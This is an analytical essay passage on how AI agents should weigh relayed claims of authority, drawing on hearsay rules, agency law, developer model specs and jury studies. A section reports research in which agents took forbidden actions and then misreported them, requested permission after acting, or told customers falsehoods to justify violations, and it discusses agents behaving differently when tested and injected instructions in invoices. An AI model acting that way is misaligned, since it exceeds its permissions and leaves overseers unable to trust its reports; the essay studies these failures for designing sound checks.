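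The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the strict version in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). An FBI informant was arranging to sell cocaine through Angelo Lonardo, who had agreed to find people to distribute it. In a recorded phone call, Lonardo said he had a "gentleman friend" with some questions. The informant then spoke to the friend about quality and price, and later agreed with Lonardo that Lonardo would move the cocaine from the informant's car to the friend's in a parking lot. FBI agents arrested Lonardo and William Bourjaily there, just after the cocaine went into Bourjaily's car, and found more than $20,000 in cash.

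To use Lonardo's recorded words against Bourjaily, prosecutors had to show that the two men were conspiring. The Court held that they had to show this was more likely than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. It also held that the judge could consider Lonardo's words in deciding this, because judges are generally not bound by the hearsay rules when they decide whether evidence is admissible. The words were more convincing in combination with Bourjaily's conduct, since Lonardo had described a buyer who would come to a particular parking lot and Bourjaily came there.

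The Court did not decide whether Lonardo's words would have been enough on their own. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the outcome, thought that a statement could not be the sole support for its own admission, according to LexPlug's *Bourjaily v. United States*. A 1997 amendment to the rule adopted that position. U.S. Courts summarized it as confirming that judges must consider the statement but providing that its contents "do not alone suffice". The amendment covers authorized speakers and employees as well as conspirators. According to the committee's note, the further evidence can include the speaker's identity, the context, or facts that corroborate what the speaker said.

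A payment agent could treat the claim "I may approve invoices for Dana" in much the same way. The claim can help the agent decide what to look for, perhaps an entry in the company's list of approval limits. If there is no such entry, the agent should not release money based on the claim.

The committee's list of further evidence may be too broad for this purpose. For example, proof that the planning agent sent the claim doesn't show that the agent has the authority it describes. Rule 801(d)(2) can use a fairly low standard because it governs only whether a jury may hear a statement, which the other side can then attack. But the payment agent sends the money once it accepts a claim of authority.

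### Apparent authority

Agency law determines whether a representative's promise binds the person represented, called the principal. The American Law Institute summarizes the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which courts often follow. A representative has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to him, that the principal wants him to act.

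A representative who has no actual authority can still have apparent authority. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, an outsider must reasonably believe that the representative has authority, and that belief must be "traceable to the principal's manifestations", which means the principal's own words or conduct. A company can create apparent authority by giving someone the title of purchasing manager, or by paying for his previous orders without complaint, but he can't create it himself by saying he has it.

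A person who believes a messenger's false claim of authority can bear the loss, as happened in the English case *Armagas v. Mundogas* (1986). Armagas was buying a ship and wanted the seller, Mundogas, to charter it back for three years. The Mundogas manager who handled the negotiations had no general authority to agree to this, as Armagas knew, but he falsely said that he had obtained specific approval. The House of Lords held that Mundogas was not bound by the charter, because Armagas had relied on the manager's word about his own authority and nothing Mundogas itself had done suggested that he had the approval.

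Dana wrote that the company should make the Ortega payment once legal had signed off. The payment agent's belief that she approved the payment does descend from that message, through two relaying agents, but the belief that the company may pay now comes from the planning agent's omission of her condition. To check whether a belief is properly "traceable" to Dana, the payment agent has to compare it with what she wrote, so the test requires her stored message.

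Agency law also limits how authority passes down a chain. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a representative can appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The principal's trust in a representative doesn't automatically extend to anyone the representative hires.

The limit on appointment seems just as sensible for AI agents. If the planning agent creates a temporary agent to deal with Ortega, the temporary agent should have no power to order payments unless the company allowed the planning agent to pass that power on. Responsibility for an appointment is harder to apply to AI agents. A human representative who picks a careless subagent may have to pay for the damage, which gives him a reason to choose well. The planning agent cannot pay damages, so the company has to set the limits on delegation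 beforehand.

The apparent authority rule is useful here for its reasoning that the person who will bear the consequences should be the source of the authority. The payment agent would not have to pass it as a legal test. Apparent authority protects outsiders, while the payment agent belongs to the same company as Dana, and the Restatement regards a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it, not as a legal agent.

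### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about messages from other agents

The two developers' rules follow similar reasoning, although neither developer presents them as agency law. The constitution that Askell and colleagues wrote for Anthropic's models treats a subagent's output as information, so a subagent's report that "Dana has approved" would not count as an approval.

If the planning agent is the orchestrator, its position gives its instructions some authority but doesn't determine how much. Askell and colleagues compare an operator to a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer", who should get less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do. They also write that an operator can expand what users may do, but cannot give users more trust than the operator has. By the same logic, an orchestrator that has no power to approve payments could not give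 a subagent that power by sending it an instruction.

That version of the constitution dates from January 2026. Anthropic calls it a "living document" and promises to keep an up-to-date version on its website.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, is more explicit about levels. It ranks the document's own fixed rules highest, followed by messages from OpenAI, the developer and the user. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers quoted text, file attachments, and messages from tools and the model itself. The model should treat an instruction from any of these sources as information unless someone higher up has delegated authority to that source.

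Delegation can be narrow. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a shop's assistant to follow a customer's saved preferences about style but ignore any that affect substance. The preferences include a particular closing line and whatever shipping discounts the customer wants, so the assistant should use the closing line but refuse free shipping. Delegation can also be implicit, as when a user asks for a new software feature and the model follows the instructions in the project's README file.

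Another example more closely resembles the Ortega payment. A user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page so that the instructions include disabling two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the assistant to check with the user before changing anything. The user did tell the assistant to follow the page, but she presumably did not mean to authorize whatever an attacker might write there. Dana also gave permission, but it covered less than the message that reached the payment agent.

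The 2025 *Model Spec* also calls for an agreed scope for longer tasks, recorded with details such as the permitted tools, a maximum cost and a deadline. Only the original user or developer can approve a wider scope, and an assistant that delegates work must ensure that its subagents, and their subagents, stay within the original one. If Dana's condition about legal were in that record, the payment agent could read it there even if every relaying agent left it out of its messages.

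OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so messages from tools and other model output probably still rank low. He also reports a new note that the model should not use delegation or indirect action to get around a restriction. A planning agent that may not make a payment should therefore not have the payment agent make it. This rule restricts the sender, but the payment agent cannot tell from a message whether the sender complied.

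The new version also has a subsection named "consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other contextual evidence to understand what people intend. A relayed claim could reasonably serve as evidence of this kind. It might help the payment agent interpret an instruction it already has from Dana. Rule 801(d)(2) gives roughly the same role to a speaker's statement about his own authority.

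Both sets of rules depend on someone labeling the messages correctly. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, the developer's application sets the role of each message, and the "user" role is also a "catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". An engineer at Dana's company could deliver the planning agent's message to the payment agent as a user message, which would give it a user's authority, or as a tool result, which would give it none.

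Agency law would recognize the role label as a sensible source of authority, because assigning it is the company's own conduct, much like giving someone a job title. But companies sometimes give out titles carelessly, and an engineer may have picked the user role only because it was the easiest way to pass along some text. In that case, the company has told the payment agent to obey a sender it never meant to put in charge.

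### Accurate reports that give no authority

Separating truth from authority explains cases that the other approaches handle badly. Suppose the planning agent has relayed ten thousand approvals without a mistake and now reports, correctly, that Dana has approved a $400,000 software contract. But the company lets finance managers approve no more than $10,000. A payment agent that judged the report by the planning agent's record would trust it almost completely and pay. Making the planning agent more accurate would not help, because the report is already correct.

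An approval can also be withdrawn. If Dana approves an invoice on Monday and withdraws her approval on Tuesday, an agent that reports on Wednesday that "Dana approved it on Monday" is telling the truth, but the invoice is no longer approved. Conversely, an agent with a terrible record might attach Dana's signed approval of a $500 invoice. If the payment agent can check the signature and Dana's limit itself, the first agent's record is irrelevant to the payment.

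Technical permission can be just as misleading as an accurate report. The bank accepts the payment agent's instructions because the agent has the right credentials. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can show that an agent was technically authorized to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They propose registering AI systems to identified legal persons and checking each act against a legal document that software can evaluate. The proposal is ambitious and leaves open questions, including empirical validation. Their diagnosis applies to Dana's company even without a new registry, because the credentials show only that the payment agent *can* pay.

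Reports of what Dana said, however many there are, cannot raise the probability that she had authority to approve the contract. Someone who prefers graded weight could reply that authority is one more uncertain fact, and that the payment agent could estimate the probability that Dana had it just as it estimates the probability that she gave approval. The agent probably has to do something like this when the company's rules are unclear, but it needs evidence other than those reports.

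Agents also have a reason not to treat a probable permission as a permission. The company set a $10,000 limit so that it would know in advance who could commit its money. If its agents paid whenever they were 95% sure that somebody had the power to approve, the company would in effect be authorizing people it hadn't identified to spend beyond their limits. It might accept that for office supplies, but it should make that decision itself.

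### When the messenger may speak for the principal

Suppose the payment agent has confirmed from another source that the company authorized the intake agent to tell other agents what Dana has approved. The payment agent still has only the intake agent's word for those approvals. A rule that a messenger's word proves nothing about the messenger's authority doesn't determine what the payment agent should do next.

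English law has an answer in the Court of Appeal's 1993 decision in *First Energy v. Hungarian International Bank*. The senior manager who ran the bank's Manchester office had told a customer that he had no authority to approve a loan facility himself. He later sent a letter offering one, although head office had not approved it. The court held the bank to the offer because the bank had put him in a position where customers would naturally expect him to communicate head office's decisions. He therefore had apparent authority to announce an approval that he could not give.

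This is hard to reconcile with *Armagas*, where the manager had also reported an approval from above, but the two companies had acted differently. The bank had made its manager the ordinary channel for such news, and the court thought it unrealistic to expect the customer to check with head office every time. In *Armagas*, the Lords found nothing comparable in Mundogas's conduct.

Dana's company could likewise appoint the intake agent to announce approvals. The payment agent could then act on the intake agent's reports within limits the company set, and the company would bear the loss when a report was wrong. The planning agent would gain no authority to announce approvals, because the company appointed a different agent. The intake agent still could not approve anything itself.

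This still seems to depend on reliability. The company should appoint the intake agent to announce approvals only if its announcements are usually right, so somebody has to measure its error rate. But the company can look at the error rate before it appoints the agent and set a spending limit to match, whereas a payment agent that judges each message as it arrives has only a few seconds to decide and may be looking at a forged invoice.

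The reasoning in *First Energy* also protects companies less than it protected the bank's customer. A customer in Manchester could not easily find out what head office had decided. A payment agent can look up Dana's message with one query, so it is less justified in relying on an announcement, and the company has less need to appoint an announcer. Appointing one makes more sense where the approval leaves no record that the payment agent can read, for instance because Dana gives it by telephone to a voice system that keeps no recording.

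People outside the company will rely on whatever its agents tell them. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority, but Dana's company faces a similar practical risk. If its planning agent tells Ortega that payment is approved, the company may have trouble explaining afterwards that the agent was only passing on a rumor.

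### Where the first evidence of authority comes from

A harder objection is that every proof of authority is a statement by someone. The payment agent can check the planning agent's claim against the list of approval limits, but somebody wrote that list. If a finance director wrote it, the payment agent could ask who gave the director that power, and then who appointed those people. A rule that nobody can establish their own authority by asserting it therefore seems to require an endless series of statements by other people.

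Companies and banks already face this problem. Before a bank accepts instructions for a company's account, it commonly asks the company secretary to certify which officers may sign. This does not prove the secretary's own authority, so banks often want a second officer to certify the secretary's signature. Two officers could still conspire, but the bank stops checking once a false statement would need several people's cooperation and would leave evidence of who made it. It does not investigate the company back to its founding.

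The standard in *Bourjaily* is similarly practical. The judge needed some evidence of the conspiracy besides Lonardo's words, but he could rely partly on those words and did not have to eliminate all doubt. Bourjaily's arrival at the parking lot provided the additional evidence, because Lonardo could not have made a stranger turn up with the money just by what he said on the telephone.

For the payment agent, the series can stop at records that people control and agents cannot change. These might include the standing instructions in its system prompt, the list of approval limits and the store of users' original messages. Dana's company could get these wrong, and an employee could tamper with them. But a mistake there would be the company's own, and agency law generally holds the company responsible for it. A planning agent that had lost a condition from its context also could not spread that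 error into the records.

Those records do not remove the hearsay problem, because the payment agent still has to trust the software that attributed the stored words to Dana. Operative words are exempt from the hearsay rule only for their own content, and somebody must still prove that Dana used them. Before it pays, the payment agent therefore needs good evidence of what Dana wrote, and the argument from authority adds that it also needs a source other than the messenger for the power to approve.

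The additional requirement is easy to apply if the company decides in advance which sources its payment agent will accept as proof of authority, and identifies which agents can write to each source. If the planning agent can edit the list of approval limits, an entry naming the planning agent is no better proof of its authority than its own claim.

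## The case for testing AI agents as machines instead of judging them as witnesses

American courts would probably not treat the planning agent's message as hearsay, because a program wrote it. Rule 801(a) defines a statement as a person's assertion, and Rule 801(b) defines the declarant as the person who made it, so a message that an AI agent composes has no declarant. On this view, a company should test its planning agent as it would a thermometer, by measuring how often it is wrong, instead of looking for equivalents of the oath and cross-examination.

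Because the definition requires a human speaker, the hearsay rule does not exclude the planning agent's message in the Ortega payment, even though that message omitted Dana's condition. The chain of reports about Dana would fail Rule 805 at that message only if a court overlooked the requirement. Any protection therefore has to come from outside the hearsay rule.

### The tack on the map

Border Patrol agents arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border on January 17, 2003, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally. He testified that he had still been in Mexico, waiting for a smuggler's instructions, and that the agents must have crossed the border by mistake in the dark. One agent had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a handheld GPS device. The prosecution showed a Google Earth satellite image in which a digital tack labeled with those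 coordinates was clearly north of the border.

The defense objected that the image and the tack were hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, Judge Kozinski (2015) rejected the objection for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. He reasoned that a satellite image, like a photograph, asserts nothing. The tack does assert that the coordinates belong at that spot. A tack placed and labeled by hand would be "classic hearsay", like an X on a paper map marked "hidden treasure". But when a user types in coordinates, the program works out where the tack goes, so no person makes the assertion. Five other federal appeals courts had already held that machine statements are not hearsay.

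Nobody at the trial had explained how the tack got onto the image, so the appeals judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves and got an identical tack. No court can run this test on a human witness. One repetition was convincing because Google Earth should put the same coordinates in the same place every time. A language model can respond differently to the same message, so a company would have to give Dana's sentence to the planning agent many times and count the results.

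Kozinski accepted that a machine might malfunction or give inconsistent results, or that someone might tamper with it. He treated these as problems of authentication, which requires a party to show that evidence is what the party claims it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party do this for a process or system by describing it and "showing that it produces an accurate result". The data put into the machine must also be accurate. Lizarraga-Tirado had objected only to hearsay, so the prosecution never had to prove that Google Earth was reliable.

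### Machines that pass on human words

Some machines only carry what people say. Andrea Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), gives the example of an email saying that John ran a red light. The assertion is the writer's, and the software is a conduit. She concedes that the line between conduit and source is not always sharp. An automatic transcription service can badly garble the words of a speaker with a heavy accent, so a reader of the transcript depends on the service's accuracy in a way that someone listening to a tape does not.

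The system that stores Dana's message is a conduit, and a program can check whether a copy is exact by comparing characters. The planning agent is a source, because it chose the word "approved" and left out the mention of legal. An agent that forwards Dana's exact words under its own summary is both a conduit and a source. A receiving agent should treat the quotation as Dana's and the summary as the relaying agent's.

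Roth argues that designing a machine to report events is different from witnessing them, so she rejects the claim that a machine's programmer is the real speaker behind its output. Criminal defendants have made that claim because it would keep the output out of court unless the programmer testified. Roth cites a case in which technicians could tell whether a blood sample contained drugs only by reading the printout from a gas chromatograph, a device that identifies chemicals. Similarly, the engineer who set up the planning agent at Dana's company can explain its instructions but doesn't know what Dana wrote about Ortega.

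### Why machines still need safeguards

Machines fall outside the hearsay rule, but Roth describes three "black box dangers" that resemble the hearsay dangers: falsehood by design, inarticulateness and analytical error.

A machine can report falsehoods by design without intending anything. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during pollution tests. A machine can also learn to mislead. In an experiment Roth cites, "hungry" robots learned to suppress information that would have led other robots to food.

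Roth illustrates inarticulateness with an eyewitness who is "damn sure" about a suspect. He means about 80% sure, but a jury may take him to mean 99%. A reader could similarly misread a program's report of a "most likely" cause of death, or the planning agent's "approved" when the approval had a condition.

Analytical error covers bad code, bad inputs and bad inferences from training data. Roth notes that a system is more likely to err the less a new case resembles the ones it learned from. A planning agent that handles short requests well could therefore do worse on a thread of 40 emails.

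Roth opposes a general rule excluding evidence from risky machines. The hearsay rule depends on the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination, which are hard to adapt to machines. Courts also turned to machine evidence largely because people are unreliable. Like other critics, she doubts that the rule works well even for people. She prefers standards for designing and operating machines, access before trial so that opponents can try their own inputs, and disclosure of source code when a proper challenge requires it.

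One of her examples shows the limits of inspecting code. An expert reviewed the software of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol machine, and documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he believed could affect a reading. A court declined to exclude the machine's results, partly because he could not say with reasonable certainty that any reading had been wrong. The New Jersey Supreme Court did require changes to the program. Inspection would reveal even less about the planning agent, because no line of code specifies how a language model summarizes an approval. A company has to learn that mainly by testing what the model writes.

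In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth groups machines with absent declarants as sources whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose. This grouping weakens the contrast between machines and witnesses. A company could test its agents as machines and still use the list of hearsay dangers to decide which errors to look for.

### Proposed Rule 707

In federal court, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. An expert who relies on AI has to meet this test. But the test does not clearly apply to a witness who only operated the system, such as someone who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works.

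The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and took public comment from August 15, 2025, to February 16, 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer. According to National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), the proposed text applied to "machine-generated evidence" that was offered without an expert and would fall under Rule 702 "if testified to by a witness". A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments, according to the law firm Steptoe.

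According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem yet to solve, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some wanted the proposed rule to set its own standards. In the hearing documents from U.S. Courts, one commentator objected that readers would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to apply it to models and algorithms. The Washington Legal Foundation warned in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule's text would probably encourage unreliable evidence.

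On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It revised the draft, which now covers "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof. Furman's report for the June 3 and 4 meeting of the Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting committees, listed Rule 707 as an item for information, so the meeting had no recommendation to approve it.

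The advisory committee instead planned to consult technology experts at a mini-conference in the fall, which Lexvisio (2026) dates to October 15. The committee also wanted advice on deepfakes, realistic fabrications made with AI. OpenAI told the U.S. judiciary that day that there might never be a scientific way to detect them all, according to Epoch Times Taiwan's *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026). The prospects for new rules look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI.

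Rule 707 would apply only to evidence in court, and only to output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, so it would not govern messages between AI agents. Saying "Dana has approved payment" takes no expertise, so the rule probably would not cover that message even at a trial.

The draft's explanatory note is still a useful guide to testing. Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce its output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. But that party can overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by producing validation studies that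 show a low error rate. Parties offering a language model's output would often have to rely on this exception. The note also treats Rule 901(b)(9) as a lower standard, so evidence that satisfies it may still fail Rule 707.

By contrast, the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin would expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The hearsay rule would stop the officer from repeating another person's conclusion this way, and its exceptions could sort good AI statements from bad ones. Furman's report argues that the hearsay rule is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, which an AI process cannot undergo.

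Bellin's proposal would handle the officer's case well. A drawback for relays between agents is that some exceptions depend on facts about people, such as how long they take to invent a lie.

### What to measure in a relaying agent

A single accuracy figure for the planning agent would hide the error that matters most in the Ortega case. The company should test the agent on several kinds of message and count a different error for each.

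| What the relaying agent receives | Error to count |
|---|---|
| No approval from the principal | It reports an approval |
| An approval with a condition | It drops or weakens the condition |
| A document claiming that the principal approved | It reports the claim as the principal's own words |
| An approval that the principal later withdrew | It reports the approval as still in force |
| An approval without conditions | It fails to report the approval, or adds a condition |

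The tests work best in pairs. An engineer could give the planning agent the same thread twice, once with "Pay the Ortega invoice once legal has signed off" and once with "Pay the Ortega invoice". If the agent reports a plain approval both times, it has lost the condition. The company should repeat each pair, since the agent may keep the condition in nine runs and lose it in the tenth.

The company would also need separate results for different tasks. An agent might handle invoices well and software contracts badly, or make most of its mistakes after the system has summarized a long thread. This makes testing more expensive. If each result needs the 299 faultless cases that rule out an error rate above 1%, testing 12 combinations of task and thread length would take about 3,600 cases. A program can generate and run them, but someone has to make sure the cases resemble real messages.

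The company should record each result together with the model version, the prompt and the rule for summarizing old messages. If the version, prompt or rule changes, the old error rate describes an agent that the company no longer uses.

### How often agents misreport permission

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) used a similar paired design to test whether agents exceed their authority and then misreport what they did. Each task came in two versions that differed in one fact, such as a line of policy or a message from an owner, which determined whether the agent was allowed to take a certain action. The study tested four models with publicly available weights on tasks that included exporting data and granting access with simulated tools.

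The table shows how often each model took the forbidden action after reading the fact that ruled it out, and how often its subsequent report was false. The last column is the product of the two rates, assuming that every such episode ended in a report.

| Model | Took the forbidden action | False reports after doing so | Both, per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% | about 7 |
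| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% | about 4 |
| Muse | 3% | 71% | about 21 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% | about 9 |

Gemma-4 broke the rules most often but usually reported doing so. Muse broke them much less often yet produced about three times as many misreported violations. A company that chose a model only because it rarely exceeded its authority could therefore get less trustworthy reports.

Some agents acted first and then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. If the request was refused, the agent could report that it had been unable to go ahead, although it already had. Across 1,081 violations, 70% of reports were false after such a request, compared with 8% otherwise. Part of that gap reflects differences between models, since Muse often asked afterwards and gave false reports about 70% of the time whether it asked or not. After controlling for model and task, the odds of a false report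 were still seven times higher after a late request. Anyone checking an agent's permission should therefore compare the time of the request with the time of the action.

Fayyazi and colleagues also examined 894 actions in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini or o4-mini changed records in a customer service benchmark. Of these actions, 227 broke policy. In 26% of those cases, the agent had first told the customer something false that made the action look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. The researchers estimated the share at about 40% after correcting for cases their method missed. They found no such statement before any of the 667 permitted actions.

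These rates come from agents describing their own actions or the facts that would justify those actions. The planning agent is describing someone else's approval, and the study did not measure how often agents drop a condition when they relay an approval. The customer service models are also well behind today's best. The rates are a good reason to test relaying agents, but a company should not use them in a calculation about Dana's approval.

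### Agents that behave differently when it matters

Error rates are most useful when the future resembles the test. An agent that somebody is manipulating, or that has its own aim, may perform well in every test and fail on the one invoice where a false report is useful. Volkswagen's cars did very well in official tests because their software behaved differently during them.

The customer service figures show how an average can mislead even without a plot to deceive. False justifications came before about 59 of the 894 actions, or 7%, and every one of those 59 actions was forbidden. An auditor who knew only the 7% figure might think the agents fairly honest. The company should therefore calculate the planning agent's false-approval rate only from cases where no valid approval exists. Including thousands of properly approved invoices would make the rate look reassuringly low.

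Testing can also help catch an agent that recognizes tests. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, where the software did not detect a test. The company should likewise choose at random which of the planning agent's real reports to compare with Dana's stored messages, so that the agent cannot predict the checks. Random checks could still miss an agent that falsifies one report a year, about the largest payment. To measure manipulation, testers could hide instructions in invoices and count how often the agent followed them, though the result would apply only to the kinds of attack they tried.

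Treating the agent as a witness would not obviously work better. A lawyer can ask a human witness about debts and grudges and then look for evidence of them. But the planning agent's answers about its aims would come from the system under suspicion, and the company might find no outside evidence, such as a bank statement or an old quarrel, to check them against.

For this threat, the company could test the payment process instead of the planning agent. Testers could write the planning agent's messages, including any lies they like, and count how many unauthorized payments go through. The test does not depend on whether a false message comes from error, manipulation or the agent's own aims. If the payment system releases money only when it finds both Dana's stored message and legal's recorded sign-off, the count should be zero unless the testers find a way around the check. A real attacker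 might still find a way that the testers missed.

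## Whether recipients discount second-hand claims correctly: jurors and language models

Measuring the planning agent's error rate helps only if the payment agent takes that rate into account. The payment agent might instead read "Dana has approved" and treat the matter as settled, however often such reports are wrong. The debate over whether to exclude second-hand claims or weigh them is largely about how often recipients make this mistake.

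To weigh a second-hand claim properly, a recipient has to recognize that it is second-hand and discount it by about the right amount. With the invented error rates used earlier and a prior of 0.1, a message from the second of two relaying agents should leave the payment agent 53% sure that Dana approved. If the payment agent excludes the message, it stays at 10%, which is 43 points too low. If it takes the message at face value, it ends up near 100%, about 47 points too high. Taking the message at face value is slightly less accurate, and that mistake releases money, while the mistake from excluding it usually causes only a delay. Exclusion is therefore the better policy for a gullible recipient, but it wastes information if the recipient can discount the message properly.

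Sevier (2023) argues in *Evidence-Based Hearsay* that American law is too pessimistic about jurors. Courts let them weigh rival experts, biased character witnesses and eyewitnesses who may be mistaken, but exclude hearsay by default. He adds that the rule's drafters offered no experimental evidence for treating hearsay differently.

### What mock jurors did with hearsay

In an early experiment, Landsman and Rakos (1991) gave mock jurors a trial transcript and varied the strength of the hearsay and of the other evidence. According to *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence* (Kovera, Park and Penrod, 1992), the jurors said that strong or moderate hearsay mattered more to their decisions than weak hearsay did. But they were no more likely to convict after strong hearsay than after none.

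Kovera and colleagues also describe an experiment that Miene, Park, Borgida and Anderson presented in 1990, in which jurors watched a videotaped trial. Every version of the trial included circumstantial evidence. Some jurors also saw a hearsay witness, some saw an eyewitness who gave almost the same facts, and some saw both. Jurors convicted less often after the hearsay witness than after the eyewitness. Adding the hearsay witness to the circumstantial evidence did not significantly change the conviction rate, and the researchers concluded that their jurors had, if anything, undervalued hearsay. The experiment could have missed a small effect, so this result does not prove that the jurors ignored the hearsay witness.

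Kovera and colleagues could check their witnesses' testimony against the events it described, which were two scenes from the film *Anatomy of a Murder* in which a lawyer meets his client. Three graduate students watched the scenes and described them on video one day, two days or a week later. Six more students each watched one of those descriptions and repeated it after a day or a week. The mock jurors were 162 undergraduates at a hearing on whether the lawyer had invented a defense for his client. All of them saw an eyewitness, and 130 also saw a hearsay witness.

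The eyewitnesses reported 30, 20 and 11 events correctly, with fewer correct after longer delays. Hearsay witnesses averaged 13 correct events after a day and fewer than five after a week. Almost all of the hearsay witnesses' errors were omissions. Those in the one-week group left out about 53 events each and invented fewer than two. The planning agent's message to the payment agent had the same kind of error, because it left out something Dana had said.

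The jurors correctly rated hearsay witnesses as less accurate than eyewitnesses (4.19 against 5.36), although that comparison used only about 40 of the jurors. They also correctly rated hearsay testimony higher when the witness had waited a day rather than a week, even though nobody told them about the delay. But they could not tell the good eyewitness from the poor one.

Among the hearsay witnesses who waited a week, jurors gave the one who had heard the most accurate eyewitness 2.69 for quality of testimony, and the one who had heard the least accurate 4.38. Jurors may have been judging the messenger's performance rather than the quality of the original source. The experiment had only one student in each condition, so the difference could also come from the individuals. The possibility matters for AI agents because a language model writes fluently whether its source is good or bad, so a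 receiving agent would learn little about the source from how well the message is written.

In *Testing Tribe's Triangle*, Sevier directly examined how mock jurors respond to flaws in the absent speaker, known as the declarant. The jurors read about a criminal case in which either the declarant or the witness in court had a weakness, such as having been unable to see the event. They discounted the evidence by the same amount either way. In a second experiment, mock jurors discounted the evidence more as the number of links increased.

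Sevier later repeated the test of multiple hearsay with 200 people recruited online and analyzed the answers of the 156 who passed his comprehension and attention checks. They read about a theft of about $300 from a convenience store. In one version, an employee who saw the thief testified. In the others, his account came from the store manager, from the owner who had heard it from the manager, or from the owner's business partner. Participants rated the strength of this evidence on a scale from one to seven.

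| Who testified | Links between the eyewitness and the court | Average strength |
|---|---|---|
| The employee who saw the theft | 0 | 4.09 |
| The manager | 1 | 3.23 |
| The owner | 2 | 2.88 |
| The owner's business partner | 3 | 2.15 |

In another of Sevier's experiments, with 118 usable participants, a customer saw the theft and called 911. His identification of the thief scored 5.51 when he testified, and 4.69 when the 911 operator repeated it because the customer had died. It scored lower still when the prosecutor had the operator testify instead to protect the customer from cross-examination. The participants evidently considered why the customer was not testifying, as English civil courts are meant to do under the Civil Evidence Act.

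### What the jury experiments leave untested

The experiments show that people discount hearsay, but they don't show whether people discount it by the right amount. Sevier did not tell participants how often the manager or the owner garbled a story, so there was no correct rating to compare with theirs. The fall from 4.09 to 2.15 could be too large or too small. Miene and colleagues' results suggest that the discount is too large, in which case jurors would give good evidence too little weight even after the court had admitted it.

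Participants' decisions also did not closely follow their ratings of the evidence. In Sevier's first experiment, the average strength rating fell from 4.09 to 2.78 across the three hearsay versions combined, but the rated likelihood of guilt fell only from 5.42 to 4.85. Other evidence may partly explain this, since police had found the defendant two blocks away with $400 in his pocket. Kovera and colleagues found that witness quality did not affect verdicts. A company cares mostly about the decision, so it should count the payments its agent makes and not rely on how sceptical the agent sounds.

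Kovera and colleagues list further limitations of their study. Their witnesses faced no cross-examination, the jurors did not see a full trial, and people might judge hearsay differently in a case with strong emotional appeal. The researchers expected cross-examination and warnings from a judge to make jurors even more sceptical, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

The most important difference for AI agents is that participants in the experiments knew who had relayed the claim. Sevier's participants read that the owner had heard the story from the manager, who had heard it from the employee. The payment agent reads only "Dana has approved payment of the Ortega invoice", which doesn't mention the two agents that relayed it. Jurors who are good at discounting a visible chain may do no better than anyone else when the chain is hidden.

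Sevier would instead base the hearsay rule on a party's dignity in being able to question an accuser, and would exclude only statements that accuse someone of wrongdoing. He bases this on his earlier study, in which 79% of participants explained their dissatisfaction with a hearsay trial in terms of fairness to the defendant. If he is right, courts could have a good reason to exclude some hearsay even when jurors are perfectly competent. The argument has little force here because the payment agent accuses nobody, though Dana has an interest in not being blamed for an approval she never gave.

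### Knowing where a claim came from

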